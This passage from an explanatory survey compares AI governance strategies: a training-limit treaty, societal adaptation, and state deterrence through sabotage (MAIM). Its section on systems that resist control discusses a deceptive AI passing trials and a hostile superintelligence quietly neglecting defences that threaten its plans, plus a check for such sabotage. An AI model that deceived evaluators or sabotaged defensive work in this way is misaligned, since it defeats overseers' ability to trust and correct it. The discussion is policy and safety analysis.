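### Why the limits apply to training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) explains why the seemingly simpler policy of letting developers train any model and banning only the use of dangerous ones would probably fail. Once a model exists, a few chips are enough to run it. During training, developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and save intermediate versions. If a government later ordered a company to delete the model, neither the government nor the company could prove to a rival state that no copy remained. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

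The treaty's own numbers support him. He puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about 1,000 gigabytes. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring under the treaty, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold one of these models. If such a model were dangerous, inspectors would have to find every small cluster in the world, which is much harder than finding large training runs.

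Restricting training also has a weakness. The treaty lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If existing models can do much of the research, stopping new training runs is no longer enough, and governments would also need to monitor inference.

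### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. He finds fifteen pathways, in four groups.

| Group | Pathways | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; owners defeat the monitoring | None |
| Training limits | Training spreads across small clusters; algorithms improve; new methods or longer inference reduce the need for training; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods and longer inference |
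| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; a model able to survive without people gets loose | All three |
| Politics | Society depends on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement aren't believable; war or new powers make agreement harder | None |

Barnett rates six of the other ten as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The discovery of a better way to train AI, for example, is difficult to reverse because people can't unlearn it, while a government can change its mind about inspections. The pathways also contribute to one another. He marks eight of them as possible direct causes of somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. Besides weapons, that term includes any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify to do so.

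These ratings are one researcher's analysis, not measurements. Barnett attaches no probabilities or dates to the pathways, and he says there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden. The argument is much weaker for burdensome precautions, because anyone can say about almost any technology that the last chance to control it may be near.

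His recommendations for now are fairly modest:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production in few places by controlling exports of the machinery.
- Pay for or require better ways to monitor what chips do.
- Make developers report their systems' abilities and any incidents, and protect employees who speak out.
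- Start diplomacy, above all between the United States and China, by exchanging information about data centres and AI capabilities.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom himself describes an alarming form that universal prevention could take. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. He warns that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He calls building the system but leaving it mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He does not judge whether the protection would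 be worth the danger.

The MIRI treaty needs much less surveillance than this. AI chips are scarce and expensive, unlike glass and batteries, so inspectors can watch data centres, chip factories and some thousands of researchers and leave everyone else alone. But this works only while dangerous training needs many chips. The MIRI researchers cite a rate of improvement at which the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do work that first took 16. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI researchers think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. The surveillance therefore stays narrow only because the treaty also limits research.

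Narrow surveillance can still concentrate power. Two governments would decide what AI anyone in the world could train, and either could veto a change to the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path leads to a worse concentration of power, with perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting the new powers to specific purposes and sharing control of them among several countries.

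Their comparison only partly answers the worry. It concerns a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which the same researchers doubt anyone can soon build. Their earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or similar bad outcomes as "mid" both for the halt it proposed and for continued private development with light regulation, and as "high" for a race led by the American government. So even by their own ratings, a halt is clearly better on this risk only if the alternative is a government race.

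### Limits on research

Supporters of the treaty concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the United States it might also be unlawful. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The question arose in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

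Scher and colleagues answer that the restricted field is small and that most researchers want lawful, respectable jobs. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as biologists did in 1975 at the Asilomar conference on combining DNA from different organisms.

This is a good answer for research that needs a large laboratory, but a much weaker one for a new idea that a few people could develop on ordinary computers. The researchers admit that such work would be hard to detect. A single invention can also matter a great deal. The researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Officials would also face Szilard's problem, because people could use a precise list of forbidden topics to learn where to look.

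Interviews with human researchers become less useful as AI takes over the research. This is one reason Barnett wants governments to act before systems can automate AI research.

### The benefits people would lose

A halt that lasted decades could delay medicines and economic growth that people badly want. To limit the loss, the treaty would leave today's models in use and make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Its proposers still admit that it would mean forgoing useful abilities, giving up the American lead in AI, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

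They reply that no benefit justifies a 10% risk of extinction. This is persuasive if the halt removes most of the risk and nothing less drastic would. But Scher and colleagues also say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a five-year pause to remove most of it has little reason to accept a thirty-year one. How long the halt should last therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that.

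The public may be more willing to wait than this objection suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found similar support. But agreeing with that statement is easier than accepting foreign inspectors or a ban on certain research.

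### States that refuse

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also reports an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced investments of over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. But MIRI's researchers agree that stopping alone would achieve little, which is why they want China in the treaty from the start.

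Whether both governments would join matters more. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither was worried enough to join, but they expect leaders who understood the danger to act. There is some precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust.

Nuclear history is less encouraging about other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, then left and built them. The world has so far survived these four failures, but a treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent every one. The MIRI researchers recognise this, and would have members use sanctions and eventually force against a country that went ahead. Barnett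 expects that leaders who are frightened enough to restrain their own developers would also be willing to carry out such threats.

A halt could also collapse if its own members stopped trusting it. Scher and colleagues describe leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere and must decide whether to trust the treaty or cancel it and build superintelligence themselves. If they cancelled it, the race would resume with even less trust than before.

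### A halt, or only the means to impose one

Many of these objections are to stopping AI now, which not everyone in this camp demands. Barnett and Scher distinguish a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to impose one. They want both, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the switch. A government might also use the switch's monitoring against terrorists, or to slow AI development without stopping it. Barnett's five recommendations would help build the switch without committing anyone to use it.

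This more moderate position is easier to defend because it is less disruptive and postpones the decision about whether to halt until people know more. But the switch may stop working while they wait. None of Barnett's five recommendations would stop algorithmic progress, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. They also wouldn't forbid a company from training a dangerous model, although better reporting might warn the government beforehand. Anyone who wants only the ability to halt must therefore either support some limits on research and training now, which is already part of a halt, or accept that the switch will work only for a limited time.

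## The view that dangerous abilities will spread and society must adapt

If limits on AI are effective only for a while, their value depends on what people do in the meantime. A third group of writers wants to use that time to make society harder to harm. They expect a great many people to gain abilities that only a few developers have today, whatever the leading companies and governments do.

They expect this mainly because training costs fall so fast. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report that the computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of performance falls about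 a thousandfold in five years, or by half every six months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years and $100,000 in five. Kembery cautions that progress could hit a ceiling.

### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target is the most capable systems at any given time. Building these always takes enormous resources, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. It may be very expensive to develop at first, but it soon becomes cheap, so a rule against it has to cover more people every year.

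Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She accepts that AI may help terrorists kill thousands or even millions of people, and she doesn't conclude that people can ignore this danger. She criticises supporters of open models who think the argument is over once they show that permanent restrictions would fail.

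Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous ability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available. People then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability before it appears, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon.

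### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues give a framework for deciding what to prepare. They divide the path to a disaster into five steps: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most policy on advanced AI tries to change the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and works on the other three:

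- **Avoidance** makes harmful use more difficult or less attractive. Countries could agree to trace and prosecute people who attack power grids through computer networks.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their software.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. Hospitals could keep backup generators, and cities could practise restarting the grid.

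Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for warmer weather. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to preparation. They want adaptation to complement limits on developers, partly because those limits also block good uses. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model, for example, makes it less useful to medical students and to scientists fighting disease.

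### Why restriction may be brittle

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that restricting access can make people less safe. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm.

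People who hold this view object to policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Restriction also reduces competition and gives a few companies more power. If most products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Windows. A policy that depends on secrecy can fail completely after a single theft or the discovery of a cheaper way to train.

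Resilience doesn't depend on who built the attacker's model. A laboratory that refuses to sell dangerous materials to a stranger stops him whether he got his instructions from an AI system or a website.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of their proposals would help however AI develops, though they concede that some, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if necessary, but a government that changes course cannot recall open-weight models that have already been released.

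In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they ask where supporters of restriction would stop. Governments that seriously wanted to keep an ability from spreading would have to control open-weight models and even customers' access to models that companies run on their own servers. The MIRI treaty is one proposal that does state its limits.

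### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls this decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants it to be decentralised because a central protector can itself become the danger. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that people are likely to fight until the strongest party rules if attack is easy.

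He also thinks that slowing technology down cannot work forever on its own, because whoever cheats gets ahead. In a second essay, he writes that he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Bostrom's proposal to put cameras on everyone is an extreme case of the second approach. The protections Buterin has in mind include secure software, clean indoor air and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and warn them about manipulation.

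### An example: AI help with making a pathogen

An AI model might be able to guide a novice through making a known, dangerous virus. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for this ability had already begun, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. She lists several defences but calls them a non-expert's sketch, and she doesn't estimate how long they would take to build. The table gives a rough comparison.

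| Measure | What it could stop | What it would miss | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | A novice buying the virus's genetic material | Suppliers that don't screen; people who can make the DNA themselves | Getting every country with suppliers to require it |
| Detection | Silent spread, if people act on the warning | The first infections | Equipping and staffing laboratories in many places |
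| Vaccines | Much of the illness and some of the spread | Infections before the doses arrive | Development, testing, manufacture and delivery |
| Protective equipment | Infection of the people wearing it | Everyone without it | Filling and renewing stockpiles before an outbreak |

Of these measures, only screening could prevent the attack. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who is buying. Developing the software for this is easier than getting every supplier to screen. Screening is largely a weakest-link good, because one careless supplier willing to ship abroad may be enough for an attacker.

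Earlier detection gives the other measures more time. The common PCR test finds only sequences that its designers already know, so spotting a new virus takes more complicated methods. Suppose infections double every three days and a better system detects the outbreak at 100 infections instead of 10,000. That gives about 20 more days, enough to hand out masks from a stockpile but far too few to develop a vaccine.

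Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and mass vaccinations began about 11 months later, in December. It took roughly another year to fully vaccinate half of the world's population. Known viruses are easier to prepare for because governments can stockpile vaccines, as some have done for smallpox. Preparing for a new virus means using the buffer to build factories and develop treatments that work against many viruses.

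Until the vaccines arrive, people have to slow the spread by other means. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, gives rough figures for this. He suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening their immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of

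4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would bring this down to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing. If better air only halved transmission, the total reduction would be 9-fold, and measles would keep spreading. The original strain of Covid-19, which spread to around 3 others per case, would still die out. These reductions are guesses about technologies mostly not yet in wide use, and fitting filters and lamps in most of the world's buildings would be an enormous job.

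How much of this can be done depends on how long the buffer lasts. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If the buffer for this ability began in early 2025, it would end around 2027 by Toner's estimate and would already be over by Kapoor and Narayanan's. Two years might be enough to build larger mask stockpiles and pass screening laws in some of the main supplier countries, but a few months would allow little more than buying what factories already make.

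### Harms without a good defence

Buterin was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when there is a choice. But he points out that police hunt murderers because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible.

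Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He expects people to find defences against these too, but his only support for this is intuition. He also argues that a defence doesn't have to be complete, because a good chance of failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. That may be true, but it wouldn't deter the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would accept their own destruction. If one such person could make a weapon that nobody could withstand, society could do little to adapt beyond restricting the materials.

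### Adapting too slowly

Even where a defence is possible, governments may not build it in time. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky observed that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in preventing the next disaster. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations are slow to change how they work. This is a problem for their view because hospitals and power companies would be slow to adapt for the same reason. They acknowledge in their later essay that attackers don't have to wait for this slow process, and that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience. They reply that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but hard to follow within a few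 months.

Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

Buterin proposes two measures to gain more time. He would first make people legally liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give those owners a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This is close to Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", even though Buterin strongly believes in defensive technology. He calls both measures temporary because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

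### Systems that resist control

The case for adaptation is weakest against loss of control, and Toner says her argument doesn't cover it. Bernardi and colleagues include an example of loss of control in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval and, if things go wrong, having government agencies remove the harmful systems from their positions. Removal would work only if the systems couldn't prevent it.

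Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because further research might show that it isn't a risk. They expect organisations to try a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, and to treat deception as an engineering problem. But trials in minor roles don't solve Karnofsky's King Lear problem, because a deceptive system could pass them all.

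Only Buterin argues directly that people could survive a hostile superintelligence. His argument holds only if the superintelligence does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot disable everybody's computer defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they needn't defend themselves. He thinks other AI systems, slightly less capable but loyal to their users, could help meet these conditions.

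Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The hostile systems would also design the defences, and could neglect those that threatened their plans. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a developer could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed a great idea, the developer should become suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the developer's staff would ever agree that such a gap was evidence of sabotage.

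They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy systems six months behind the hostile ones would lose, while Davidson thought six months would matter little if taking over also required years of physical construction. Either way, defenders would need at least one capable AI they could trust. Unlike masks and DNA screening, Buterin's defence against a superintelligence therefore works only if some developer has solved alignment.

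### What adaptation asks of developers

All these writers still want something from AI companies. Bernardi and colleagues want leading developers to work with governments and outside experts to test models before deployment, to report their development plans and the risks they find, and to release models in stages. They also want governments to encourage companies to give defenders AI systems for countering threats caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Buterin wants more alignment research, slower progress towards superintelligence, and possibly a treaty, with no exemption for armies, on the most advanced hardware.

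Toner and Buterin disagree about open-weight models. Toner values the months or years during which developers keep their newest models private. Buterin worries more about one developer getting far ahead of everyone else, so he sees some spread of AI as a protection. But he doesn't think openness alone justifies speeding up the most advanced AI.

Toner's buffer also depends on developers who don't share her concerns. It ends when any developer publishes a model with the dangerous ability, even if all the others keep theirs private. Careful developers can't prevent that, but they can give people more time to prepare by reporting the ability as soon as they find it in their own tests.

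## The view that rival states will deter one another

A government that fears another country's AI project can threaten to wreck it, without waiting for a treaty or for its own defences to be ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put this threat at the centre of their *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the standoff they expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

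Like Aguirre, they expect governments to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. The rival might use the system to invent weapons that make even nuclear forces useless, or might lose control of it, and promises of peaceful use won't reassure anyone. But they are more hopeful than Aguirre, because the rival can foresee the sabotage and so has a reason not to try for dominance.

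They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", a version of Carlsmith's capabilities loop in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. A lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous gap in ability before anyone else could catch up.

Sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. A worried state would begin by spying, then secretly disrupt the rival's AI project, openly attack its computers, physically attack its data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss beforehand what response each action would provoke, and to avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that only a large attack could stop them.

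The strategy's two other parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. A state could therefore keep building AI under MAIM, as long as it did not try to dominate the others.

### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

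This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see the project, can disable it, and roughly agree on what is forbidden, and if the project's owner believes the threat.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the forbidden act | Missiles in flight are visible, and so is where they came from | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
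| Responding effectively | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| Knowing what is forbidden | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress towards fully automated research is gradual |
| Believing the threat | The victim of a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating | The rival has to strike first, in peacetime, and risk a war |

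Wildeford and Delaney made a longer comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They listed seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and judged four to be missing from MAIM and three to be doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that much of this comparison is irrelevant because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argued that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project, and that it only has to hold for some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

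This answers some of the objections but concedes a bigger one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He says the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM each side has to stay ready to do so.

### Finding the project and judging what it can do

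Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could put its data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to bury. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which makes it easier for foreign spies to follow the work.

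But finding the building is easier than judging the progress made inside it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, and even developers can't reliably predict them before training, which is also a concern in the MIRI treaty. Those abilities can then improve considerably after training.

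Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the MIRI treaty, calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. A state could threaten other assets to get inspectors in, but he thinks there is no precedent for that and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

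Relying on poor security also risks the theft of model weights. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can spy on them. Hackers who can do that may also be able to copy the weights. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counted such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But it also gives one more actor a dangerous model, which works against the nonproliferation part of the same strategy.

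### Deciding when to strike

Even a state with excellent spies has to decide when a rival's project has gone too far. A developer can hand over research to AI gradually, so that no single step seems to justify a war. Amodei's report in September 2026 that AI was starting to speed up its own development fits this pattern, because his report didn't identify a day on which a rival should have acted.

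Abecassis adds that anyone who wants to react must do so by about the time research is fully automated, and that the final stretch to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put that stretch at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Rivals seem reluctant to test this, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

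That example is less helpful than it looks, because everyone notices when a country's electricity goes off, whereas two governments could look at the same AI project and disagree about whether anything had happened.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when states make advanced chips or gather large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could see a violation and would have time to respond. But states would also give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or get them later. His version of deterrence resembles the MIRI treaty, except that it would rely more on threats and less on consent.

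Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment that lets one country dominate the rest. A rival would then have little reason to attack. The political scientist James Fearon supports the military side of this view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He doubts that even AGI could reliably disarm a country that had hidden and protected its nuclear weapons well. A country that kept its nuclear weapons would be hard to invade or coerce, however far behind it was in AI.

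If Mazarr and Fearon are right, the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent is smaller than its proponents think. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that a leader who wrongly expects a rival to become invincible may attack anyway. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is itself the main danger. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. On her view, MAIM could make things worse if it succeeded, because it would keep states in that uncertain period for years.

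### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

A team that discovers sabotage can resume training from an earlier saved copy of the model. Hardware is difficult to destroy thoroughly. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never halted either. He acknowledges that the sample is small. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years.

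A simple calculation shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose that, compared with holding back, a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if sabotage stops it, and that sabotage works with probability s. Racing is a bad bet only if the expected loss sL exceeds the expected gain (1 − s)G, which means

s > G / (G + L).

If the prize is worth ten times the loss, L, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter a state. L may also be very small. RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja observed that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. As L approaches zero, sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed.

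Rivals could raise L by threatening more than the project. If L were as large as the prize, a threat that worked just over half the time would be enough to deter. But this would replace what deterrence theorists call denial (making the act fail) with punishment (inflicting harm in response), which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate out of control. He accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even when the odds favour racing.

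Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Protecting its project takes money and effort away from research. Rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods and so push the state towards safer ones. If the state refuses every request to negotiate, its intentions become clear. This might slow a race, but it is a more modest claim than saying that each side will hold back.

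### Strikes, accidents and war

The project's owner can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They may not even want to stop the American project. Mueller suggests China might be content to follow closely behind, copying American research and applying it faster.

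Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will fear one another's projects whatever anyone writes about deterrence, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Agreed steps, they say, at least give states a way to stop short of war. This is a fair point about where the fear comes from, but it leaves open whether planning for strikes would reduce or increase it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

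Accidents add to the danger. Fearon observes that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy broke in or its own engineers made a mistake. The same uncertainty could arise when a training run collapses for no obvious reason. A government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for an ordinary bug and retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility of an attack by AI systems with no clear operator, which a frightened government might blame on another state.

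Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by saying that the threat works without attribution, but also that a rival can take early acts of sabotage as a warning that it has crossed a line. These claims are in tension, because a rival won't take sabotage as a warning if it looks like a bug. One consolation, according to Fearon, is that states unsure of their own systems may be slower to start any complicated operation.

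Researchers at RAND have proposed the reverse of mutual vulnerability, which is to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to disperse and harden them so that an attack would be pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They say their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI. It might well make war less likely, but it would protect a reckless project as much as a careful one.

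Delaney has put rough numbers on the dispute, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the Americans by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the last two probabilities affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

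### Whom states could deter

Deterrence can restrain only people whom a rival can find and who have something to lose. Large projects run or protected by a state fit that description, but private companies fit it less well because the threat falls on their government, which then has to make them stop. Abecassis worries that governments will instead let companies continue, for fear that interfering would lose them the race.

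The threat also applies to careful developers, because a rival has little reason to care whether the country about to dominate it has good safety practices. A long lead would itself alarm other states, which is a problem for the hope that a careful leader will use one to protect everyone. Carlsmith's plan is especially exposed to this threat because large numbers of AI systems working on safety may look the same from abroad as ones working on a more powerful successor.

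Deterrence largely doesn't work on small groups, because someone running a downloaded model on a few chips has no large data centre to attack and often no government behind them that a rival could usefully threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and rely on deterrence to change what states intend and on nonproliferation to limit what rogue actors can do. Fearon considers individuals and small groups the greater worry. Like Bostrom, he is sure that some people would release a deadly pathogen if they could make one. He hopes that rival governments will cooperate against this danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects cooperation to be harder in this case, because biological research has enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to spot.

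In the example of ten developers, eight careful ones and two careless ones had a total risk of 13%. If one of the careless two were a state project and deterrence stopped it completely, the total would fall to about 9%. If both were small groups using published models, the total would stay at 13%. Deterrence could still help indirectly, since delaying a dangerous ability at the largest projects will usually delay it for everyone else too. The length of that delay depends on how closely the others follow.

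## How quickly others catch up

All four views depend on how far other developers are behind the leaders. Careful leaders can spend only as much time on safety as their lead allows. A treaty has to bind every developer that could soon match the leaders. Adaptation has to happen before dangerous abilities become common, and deterrence works only while the dangerous projects are few and large.

Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of capability also matters here. A leader can stay ahead indefinitely while one developer after another reaches a level that is already dangerous.

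### A model of how abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this. If a developer spends i dollars on training, its system's performance is

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

The function fₕ gives the FLOP the money buys, and fₐ gives the performance the developer gets from those FLOP. Both improve over time. The computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

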